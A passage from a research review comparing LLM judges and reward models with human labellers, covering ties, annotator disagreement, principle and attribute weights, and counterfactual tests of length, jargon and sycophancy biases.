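Other judges declare too many ties. In a collection of 13,952 comparisons between written arguments, people called 14% to 18% a tie, depending on whether they were judging logic, rhetoric or dialectic. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports tie rates of 63% to 74% for some combinations of model and prompt, with larger models declaring fewer ties. Landesberg found that GPT-5 tied far more pairs when it scored the two items separately than when it compared them directly. A judge's tie rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it recognises when people are indifferent, unless the prompt defines a tie as those people understood it.

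### Questions with several right answers

A reward model can't declare a tie, but it can give equally good answers similar scores. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test this with 102 questions that have many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it meets two conditions:

- Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.
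- The margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Suppose "red" scores 4.0, "green" 3.4 and "brown" 1.0. The correct answers differ by 0.6 and beat the wrong one by at least 2.4, so the model meets both conditions. If "green" scored 1.5, both correct answers would still beat the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" would be 2.5, while the gap between "green" and "brown" would be only 0.5. A policy trained on those scores would learn to say "red" nearly every time.

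Leading models in 2025 scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part of the benchmark, and an LLM judge scored highest. The best overall reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork, scored 81.

The researchers decided which answers were equally good, which is uncontroversial for colours of the rainbow. The test therefore detects arbitrary preferences between factually equivalent answers. It can't show whether a reward model gives similar scores to answers that labellers find equally helpful for different reasons, such as two letters to a landlord.

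### Where models hesitate along with people

Other research suggests that models do have trouble with the same items as people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes/no labelling task from each of 14 political-science studies. For each task, 13 models and the three researchers labelled the same 100 texts using the same written rules. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, and their labels gave the models a new set of human judgments to be compared with.

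Agreement between the human labellers ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where the labellers agreed most, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with them. On the other seven, the labellers' agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44.

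Nakamura and colleagues then held out each person in turn and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the tasks with higher human agreement, models matched the held-out person on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% of texts where they disagreed. That drop is weak evidence that models and people are uncertain about the same texts, because the third person's judgment is hard for anyone to predict when the other two disagree.

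Disagreement among the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whether they match any particular person. On the same seven tasks, two randomly chosen models gave different labels 7.5% of the time on items where all three people agreed, and 25% of the time on items where the people disagreed. The figures for the remaining tasks were similar.

To test whether vague rules were to blame, the team rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The researchers had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts again, which may have helped them. But several models also rose to between 0.54 and 0.64 in their agreement with the people, and the models had no memory of the earlier round. Two of the smallest models got worse with the longer instructions. (GPT-5.5 had helped to draft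 the original rules for all 14 tasks, which may have made them easier for models to follow.)

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion treats law as inseparable from morality. They could choose either of two opposing views or express doubt by choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten recent models answered the same questions.

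Every model chose "Hard to Say" more often when the people split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Models also agreed with people most on the questions where people agreed most with each other. Part of this pattern follows from the format, because with three options, all three people can differ only if one of them chose "Hard to Say". The opinions being judged in these cases therefore often contain little about the question. A model that detects this will choose "Hard to Say" on the right items even if it cannot predict how people would split.

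For most models, the most common mismatch was choosing "Hard to Say" where a person had taken a side. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was taking the opposite side. Two models can therefore agree with people equally often but differ in how readily they choose "Hard to Say".

### How people divide

Predicting that people will disagree is easier than predicting how their labels will split. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the spread of four models' labels with the spread of human labels on 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had sorted each comment into 28 categories, such as gratitude, annoyance and neutral. The four models labelled every comment 40 times, at several randomness settings.

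The average Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 means identical distributions) was between 0.45 and 0.59. The models' answers varied more on comments that divided people, but the correlation between the two spreads was weak (0.20 to 0.24). Models matched people best on emotions with tell-tale words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on approval and realisation, which readers have to infer from context.

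Even on comments where every person chose the same emotion, the models' divergence from them was 0.31 to 0.56, so much of the mismatch did not come from disagreement among people. Three of the four models chose "disapproval" much more often than people did and "neutral" less often. They seem to apply the categories differently, counting a mildly critical comment as disapproval.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labels from the same dataset, did better, with a divergence of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47 with the human spread. Inoshita and colleagues drew their comments from the full dataset, so RoBERTa may have seen some of them in training, which would make its results look better. Adjusting the other models' answers afterwards, by learning how often each one overused or underused each emotion, reduced their divergence by at most 14%.

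These figures have two limits. Three to five labels only roughly show how people divide, so even a second human panel would not reach a divergence of 0. Repeated answers from one model show how much its output varies, which, as Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge, is not the same as differences between readers.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict human disagreement. They varied how the models reasoned, then measured whether the models' labels varied more on items where people's labels varied more, and whether the distributions of labels matched. According to Inoshita and colleagues, they found that language models generally struggle with the task.

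### Whether a panel of judges restores the spread

Several different models might reproduce the range of human opinion even if one model can't. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on items with labels from 100 people each. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority human label.

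The judges tended to make the same errors. Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 9/4.1, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Errors were almost as strongly correlated between judges from different developers as between judges from the same one, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of independent votes to 1.9.

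A panel of ten people is also worth fewer than ten independent votes, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten of the 100 real labels for each item. These panels were worth about 5.8 independent votes on the main dataset and between 4 and 5 on the two others, still about twice the figure for the judges.

This calculation measures shared errors, so it shows only indirectly whether the judges disagree on the same items as people. A more direct measure is the correlation between the spread of the judges' votes and the spread of the human votes, which was only 0.30. The judges also agreed with each other too often. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, but at least 80% of people agreed on only 179. Even if exactly 80% of people chose a label, nine people drawn at random would all choose it only 13% of the time. On about 29 of the 319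 items, the judges' unanimous answer contradicted the human majority.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Finding contested items, matching the split of votes and matching the winner are different tasks, and a grader can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose 95% of people prefer response B in one pair and 60% prefer it in another. The table shows three invented graders. Each grader's support for B is measured from repeated verdicts or from the probability its scores imply.

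| | Support for B, 95% pair | Support for B, 60% pair | Picks both winners | Less sure about the contested pair | Average error in the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 100% | 100% | Yes | No | 22.5 points |
| Grader Y | 90% | 45% | No | Yes | 10 points |
| Grader Z | 70% | 55% | Yes | Yes | 15 points |

Grader X would look best in an ordinary agreement study. Grader Y comes closest to the real division of opinion, but in the contested pair it picks the response that fewer labellers preferred. The models in the political-science and legal studies resemble Y and Z because they are less certain on roughly the items where labellers disagree. The emotion study shows that a model can do this and still match the split between labellers poorly.

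The findings conflict on whether graders can identify contested items, since Zhang and colleagues' standard reward models failed to. The results may differ because people disagreed for different reasons. When a political text is unclear under the rules, each reader is likely to feel some doubt. But when some people like short answers and others like long ones, each of them chooses between the 53-word answer and the 356-word one without doubt. A grader with one consistent taste would show no uncertainty on such items either, so it would have to learn separately that tastes differ.

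Zhang and colleagues' small reward models had the labels needed for that. Of the graders here, only those models and RoBERTa were compared with the pool of labellers they had learned from. The others were compared with new labellers, which can show that a grader resembles people but not that it inherited its judgments from particular labellers. Among the small reward models, the Bradley–Terry version trained on every vote, including the minority's, still could not tell contested pairs from agreed ones. The distributional version, trained from the same base model on the same labellers, could do so to some extent. Keeping the minority's votes was therefore not enough without a training objective that rewarded the model for predicting how labellers would divide.

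## Which principles and qualities decide the verdict

Agreement scores can't show whether a labeller and a grader pick the same response for the same reason. But researchers can infer likely reasons by checking which qualities the chosen responses share across many verdicts, and then compare how much weight people and graders give each reason.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

For *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues borrowed an idea from legal theory. A court has discretion where the law doesn't settle a case, and a labeller has discretion where the principles don't settle which response is better. The team starts with a list of principles and notes which of two responses fits each principle better, if either does. A principle "favours" the response that fits it better. Each pair of responses then belongs to one of three classes:

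- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

Three principles could apply to the tenant's case: do what the user asks, avoid harm, and refer people to professionals. They conflict, because the first favours the firm letter and the other two favour the softer letter with its warning and advice line. If the tenant had also asked about the risks, all three would favour the softer letter. If two letters differed only in how they greet the landlord, none of the three would favour either one, which is a case of indifference.

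*Discretion arbitrariness* is the share of consensus pairs on which a rater picks the response that no principle favours. *Principle supremacy* covers conflicts. For any two principles, it is the share of their conflicts in which the rater picks the response favoured by one rather than the other. Ties by the rater don't count in either measure. Suppose labellers and a grader have these supremacies:

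| Conflict | Labellers | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| "Avoid harm" wins against "refer to professionals" | 60% | 40% |
| "Refer to professionals" wins against "do what the user asks" | 67% | 75% |
| "Avoid harm" wins against "do what the user asks" | 75% | 67% |

*Priority weights* turn these shares into a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses:

σ(w_c − w_c′) ≈ supremacy of principle c over principle c′

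With the lowest weight set to 0, the labellers' weights are 1.10 for avoiding harm, 0.69 for referring to professionals and 0 for doing what the user asks. The grader's weights are 0.69 for avoiding harm, 1.10 for referring to professionals and 0 for doing what the user asks. If no weights reproduce all the shares exactly, principles that conflict more often have more influence on the fit.

*Discretion discrepancy* is the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite orders. The labellers and the grader disagree on one pair out of three, so their discrepancy is 33%. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed rankings give 100%, and unrelated rankings average about 50%.

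Discrepancy depends only on the order of the principles, so it can't show whether a grader exaggerates people's priorities. If people put harm ahead of the user's request in 75% of conflicts and a grader did so in 99%, the discrepancy could still be 0%. Two principles with nearly equal weights can also swap places by chance.

### How closely the rankings match

Buyl and colleagues used 2,354 response pairs from the harmlessness test set of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. Their 21 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write rules for a language model. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and decided which response, if either, fitted each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

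Judging by their choices, the HH-RLHF labellers gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as expected in data about harmlessness.

The team trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on each dataset. These models correctly predicted 75% to 79% of the labels on unseen pairs. The table shows each rater's discrepancy with the labellers. The standard errors are roughly 3 to 8 percentage points.

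| Rater | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model, trained on the dataset | 14% | 16% |
| Mistral reward model, trained on the dataset | 21% | 16% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |
| Llama policy, before and after training | 69%, 71% | 51%, 52% |
| Mistral policy, before and after training | 39%, 44% | 42%, 48% |

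The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14% means that about 30 pairs are in the opposite order. The reward models trained on a dataset's labels therefore reproduced most of its labellers' ranking. The most downloaded reward models, which had also learned from other datasets, matched that ranking less closely. We would expect both results if reward models learn their priorities from labels.

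DeepSeek-V3's results complicate this explanation. The team had not trained it on either dataset, yet it matched the PKU-SafeRLHF labellers as closely as the specially trained reward models did. On HH-RLHF, its ranking was no closer to the labellers' than a random one. DeepSeek-V3 ranks helpfulness higher than the other two general models do, and the combined PKU-SafeRLHF labels also favour helpfulness. A grader can therefore match labellers' priorities without learning them from those labellers. The trained reward models' lead over GPT-4o and Claude on PKU-SafeRLHF is also small enough to be due to chance.

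The policies were no closer to the labellers after training with the reward models than before. This is weak evidence about what the policies would write, because training had rewarded them for writing responses and the team tested them by asking which of two responses was better. The Llama policy may also have been bad at making comparisons. On HH-RLHF it picked against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than flipping a coin. (Training can also push a policy away from its labellers' preferences even when the reward model has learned them well.)

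### A ranking that depends on GPT-4o

The arbitrariness figures are hard to interpret because GPT-4o determined what counted as consensus. Labellers picked against the consensus on 29% of pairs that had one in HH-RLHF and 14% in PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, because its picks were mostly being compared with its own judgments. A labeller whose pick counts as arbitrary may have been careless, but may also have read a principle differently or cared about something missing from the list of principles, such as accuracy.

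The use of GPT-4o as arbiter casts less doubt on the discrepancy figures. Every rater's ranking depends on how GPT-4o read the principles, and GPT-4o's own ranking still differed from the labellers' by 35% and 25%. But another arbiter might have produced different rankings for everyone.

The labellers were also not told to apply these principles. Anthropic let its workers rely on their own intuitions, and the Peking University team wrote its own rulebook. In both datasets, GPT-4o rated each of the 21 principles as favouring neither response in more than half of the pairs. Several principles overlap, such as respecting human rights and valuing human equality. If two principles usually favour the same response, a labeller who cares about only one of them will seem to care about both.

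The "human" ranking of principles describes labellers as a group. Suppose half the labellers always put avoiding harm first and the other half always put the user's request first. The group would favour each principle in half of the conflicts, so it would appear to weigh them equally, although no labeller does. A reward model that learned equal weights would match the group's overall ranking but not the priorities of any individual labeller.

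The study didn't have a second group of people answer the same question, so it can't show how much two human rankings normally differ. The nearest comparison is in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the rankings from separate verdicts on helpfulness and safety differed from the ranking for the combined labels by 26% and 32%. Changing the question shifted people's ranking at least as much as replacing the people with GPT-4o or Claude did.

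### Whether graders read a rule the same way

An arbiter matters less if capable models all interpret written rules the same way. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's model specification, a long public document on how its models should behave. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for one paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole specification and judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

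Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two raters, was 0.42.

The team read cases of disagreement and found that most came from graders interpreting the rules differently rather than overlooking something. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The grader o3 accepted it because everything in it was correct. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. In another case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved, citing a passage that lets the model push back when a request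 conflicts with the user's interests. Claude disagreed, citing an exception that allows models to transform text the user provides. No grader was consistently the strictest.

These interpretive choices can change the result of an evaluation. Of the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, 9.7% had no passing response from any of the five models when graders decided by majority vote, compared with 49.4% when one grader's objection was enough to fail a response.

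The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues collected no human verdicts on compliance, so the study can't show which grader applies the rules as people would. It does show that even detailed written principles leave many decisions to an LLM judge, much as instructions leave them to labellers.

### Agreeing on the qualities but not the winner

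Raters might disagree because they see different qualities in the responses or because they weigh the same qualities differently. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *JudgeProfile*. They gave 21 LLM judges 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. Each judge picked an overall winner from each pair and, in separate calls, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or verbosity. The attribute questions didn't ask which response was better.

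Nineteen judges split 8–11 over which of two responses to a question about home workouts was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found response A more insightful. The table shows agreement between pairs of raters on contested items. For the judges, an item is contested if at least a third of them picked the less popular response.

| | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on attributes |
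|---|---|---|
| 21 LLM judges, 11,524 contested pairs | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| 7 people, 21 contested pairs | 57.6% | 92.8% |

Agreement on the winner is low because the team selected the pairs for disagreement. The high agreement on attributes suggests that judges, like people, often identify the same differences but weigh them differently.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the team counted. It included an attribute comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both response orders, which left 18.7% of the possible comparisons on the contested pairs. It could not filter the overall verdicts this way because the judges gave them only once. In a check on 19 judges, using a single answer to each attribute question lowered agreement on attributes to 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.7% agreement on winners. When the team counted "no clear difference" as an answer, the judges agreed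 less on attributes than on winners. Judges therefore mostly agree about an attribute when both see a clear difference, but they often disagree about whether there is one.

The human result is even weaker. The team hand-picked the cases to make the differences between responses easy to see, and asked about only two or three attributes per case. They also asked for the overall verdict first, which may have influenced the later answers. Twenty-one cases are far too few to estimate people's weights and compare them with the judges'.

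Judges agreed much less often on some of the attributes that most affected the verdict. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. They agreed 66.0% of the time on the correctness of the final answer and 68.4% on the quality of the problem-solving strategy. Random answers would agree half the time. Many disagreements over the winner may therefore be disagreements about facts, which changing the judges' priorities would not resolve.

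To estimate weights, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts each judge's verdicts from attribute judgments:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each d is +1 if response A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more and 0 if the answer is unclear, and b captures any general leaning towards A or B. The formula predicted about 82% of verdicts. Even when the team used the same majority view of the attributes for every judge, the judges' weights differed, with an average correlation of 0.58. Two halves of the same judge's data gave nearly the same weights, so these differences were not just noise. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

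Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute judgments and fitted new weights to the labels in each of the 17 datasets. Nine datasets had human labels, and the others had labels from AI models or benchmarks. Average agreement with labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gap between judges and labels therefore comes from how the judges weight the attributes. The right weights also varied by dataset. Always choosing the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another.

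### Recovering reasons from labels

The studies by Buyl et al. and Cao et al. each started with a fixed list of principles or attributes, so they could miss any reason that wasn't on it. Other researchers have tried to infer the reasons from the labels.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose rules that would explain the choice in each labelled pair of responses, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the labels, and discards those that don't help. An LLM judge then uses the remaining rules, called a "constitution", to try to reproduce the labels on new pairs.

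GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with constitutions as without them. The constitutions were drawn from only 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a dataset with four human verdicts on each pair. When the team reversed all the labels, constitutions drawn from the reversed labels raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 27% to 66%. The method can therefore find rules that GPT-4o would not follow by default. But when a judge already agrees with people, we can't tell from its score whether the rules describe people's reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels with the same constitutions, so a judge won't necessarily apply the priorities it is given.

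The recovered rules include some that no one would put in labelling instructions. In Chatbot Arena data, choosing the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the votes where the rule applied. In AlpacaEval, choosing the response with a numbered list matched 73%, though the rule applied to only 12% of pairs.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) looked for patterns without first asking a language model to guess the reasons. They converted each response in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how each one affected a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

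The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its labellers prefer. If both responses in every pair take the same side on an issue, the labels can't show which side labellers prefer, and a reward model can't learn that preference from them. Across seven datasets, predicting labels from the features gave 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, so a few describable qualities account for much, but not all, of what reward models learn.

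Movva and colleagues also checked the features against written explanations that some labellers had given for their choices in one dataset, Community Alignment. An LLM judge found that at least one feature present in a pair matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen features that were absent. People don't always describe their own reasons accurately, so a perfect match would not be expected.

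Labellers for different datasets had different preferences. Refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Training a reward model on both datasets would mix conflicting preferences, as training on both parts of HH-RLHF did. The team also showed that a reward model picks up the Arena voters' dislike of refusals. A model trained on Arena votes chose the safe response in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety tests, compared with 25% for random choice. When the team reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which voters had preferred harmful answers to refusals, and trained on the result, the figure rose to 46.2%.

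Individual labellers differ too. Community Alignment's labellers strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but the team estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

### Why weights are better evidence than verdicts

Suppose avoiding harm and following the user's request favour the same response in 80 of 100 pairs and different responses in the other 20. A rater who always puts avoiding harm first and one who always puts the request first will agree on 80% of the pairs, more than labellers usually do, even though their priorities are opposite. Comparing how much weight each rater gives each principle reveals the difference. It also helps predict how their agreement will change on new data, since they would agree less often on a set of pairs where the principles conflict more often.

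In JudgeProfile, Cao and colleagues measured how closely the weights behind four judges' verdicts matched the weights that best predicted the labels, with 1 meaning the same pattern. Qwen3.5 27B agreed with the labels most often (71%) but had the least similar weights (0.51). Llama 4 Scout, which had the most similar weights (0.70), agreed with the labels 67% of the time. When the team gave the smaller Qwen3.5 4B a list of six criteria to apply, its agreement rose by three points, but the similarity of its weights fell from 0.59 to 0.54.

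These similarities are only rough because many of the 87 attributes overlap. If detailed responses are nearly always long, a formula can predict the verdicts equally well whether it gives weight to detail or to length. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their constitutions, since several different lists of rules may explain a dataset equally well, and the labellers need not have had any of them in mind.

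A correctly estimated weight may still not explain why labellers preferred one response to another. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the labellers described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the labellers were probably rejecting responses that strayed from the question. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability itself would still match the labellers' weight on this dataset. The difference would appear only if someone asked about sustainability, or if researchers rewrote a response to add or remove the topic and changed nothing else.

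## Experiments that rewrite the responses

Researchers can test whether a feature such as length sways a rater by changing only that feature in a response and checking whether the rater's judgment changes. If people and models judge the same rewritten pairs, researchers can also compare how strongly the feature affects each.

### Isolating one feature

In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), people rated longer chatbot responses higher, but this correlation can't show whether they liked the length itself or the extra information that often comes with it.

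A language model can rewrite a response to change one feature, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite adds or removes the feature, and the second reverses the change. *RATE* then compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both versions contain any side effects of rewriting.

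The researchers tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, starting with "It", scored −7.6 from a reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It", the review stayed free of typos and still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect, which is zero.

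The proof that the double rewrite works assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature. The first assumption may not fully hold for length, since a model asked to lengthen a response may add facts, and one asked to shorten it may drop them. With the double rewrite, length had a much smaller effect on the scores of several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that the supposed length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

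### Five features and two measures

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to compare graders with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of responses, with more of the feature in one response than in the other.

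Three people judged each pair and could declare a tie. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required technical knowledge. The automated graders were four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, and three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The team used two measures:

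- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a rater prefers the response with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the grader's preference conflicts with the human majority's.

Two raters can have equal skews and still disagree on individual pairs, as with any match in overall rates. If two unrelated raters each have a skew of 50%, they disagree on half the pairs.

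### Where graders and people differed

The average miscalibration was 39.4%, which seems to be the figure for the reward models, since the team also uses it as the starting point for retraining them. The results varied widely by feature.

People preferred the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, and the reward models did so in 60.1%. The people in Broukhim and colleagues' study rated longer responses higher, but those responses also differed in content. When GPT-4o lengthened a response without being asked to add anything, the majority of people preferred the shorter version in most cases. In a newer test covering seven languages, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that ten of twelve LLM judges favoured longer responses more often than human labellers did.

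People preferred the response with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models picked it in 47.5%, and the two disagreed on more than half the pairs. Independent choices made at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so there was no evidence that the reward models favoured jargon in the cases where people did. The reward models and people also disagreed on more than half the pairs testing vagueness.

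Reward models matched people most closely on structure. They preferred the more structured response in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only 13% to 15% of pairs. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because two raters who each independently chose the more structured response 90% of the time would disagree on only 18% of pairs.

LLM judges favoured the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models favoured it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. The labellers read replies to someone else's opinions, so they may have been less susceptible to flattery than a user would be.

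The human majorities were not very stable. On average, 22% of individual votes went against the majority of the labeller's own panel, ranging from 14% for vagueness to 28% for length. The reward models' disagreement rate of 39.4% is clearly worse, but it would be unreasonable to expect zero. On structure, the reward models matched the majority more often than the average labeller did.

The percentages also seem to leave out pairs that people called a tie. A human skew of 33.7% can't come from 100 pairs, but it matches 30 out of 89, and 89 length pairs were left after the team removed ties and three-way splits. The study therefore shows little about how graders choose when people find neither response better.

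### Exaggerated preferences or different labels?

On Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. People mildly disliked the features on average and the reward models tended to favour them, so the models reversed this panel's preferences rather than exaggerating them. The team argues that reward models amplify small patterns in their training data, and describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but that comparison ignores the signs of the correlations.

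Testing whether reward models amplify a preference requires comparing their verdicts with the labels they learned from. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the list was preferred in 65.5% of pairs where only one response was a list, and the response with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of pairs where only one had jargon. These features correlated modestly with the training labels and more strongly with the reward models' verdicts, and the team interprets this as a sign of amplification.

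However, a strong correlation on rewritten pairs doesn't require a strong preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 54.4% win rate corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18. A reward model that had learned exactly that bonus for jargon would score the jargon version higher in every pair where nothing else differed, so its skew would be 100% even though the bonus was no larger than it should be. People's preference for lists was also stronger on the rewritten pairs than in the training labels, perhaps because the feature was easier to notice. A fairer test would compare the labels with the reward models' choices on the training pairs, or look at the size of the score gaps.

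The training labels were also mostly not human, although Bharadwaj and colleagues describe them that way. The composition of the original collection appears in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024):

| Who or what chose the preferred response | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| A rule about refusals, applied to labelled safety data | 6,709 | 8% |
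| People, through helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% |

The rule prefers refusal when a request is harmful and compliance when it is harmless. The four reward models were trained on a second version of the collection, which drops about 5,000 of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled because their prompts overlapped with a benchmark. Removing them barely changes the shares.

If the training data favour jargon, the preference may come largely from ArmoRM, and the new reward models may have reproduced it accurately. The crowdworkers who judged the rewritten pairs were also different people from those who scored HelpSteer2. The gap between −0.12 and +0.36 could therefore come from exaggeration during training, model-written labels, different human labellers, or what the base models had already learned. The LLM judges were not trained on the Skywork data, yet they also favoured long and vague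 responses more than people did, so the Skywork labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Retraining on rewritten examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial training pairs to break the link between a feature and being preferred. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the preferred one unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary Chatbot Arena examples for structure and jargon, and trained the reward models further.

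Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between people and reward models fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
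| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Retraining clearly reduced miscalibration only for jargon and vagueness. The retrained models chose the longer response less often, but their choices matched people's barely more often than before. They had learned to penalize length in general without learning when people find extra length useful.

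People did not judge the new training pairs. The method assumes that each feature is bad, as the researchers believe, but the labellers don't always agree. People liked structured responses, so teaching the models to penalise structure could only move the models away from people's preferences.

### Twelve biases in judges and reward models

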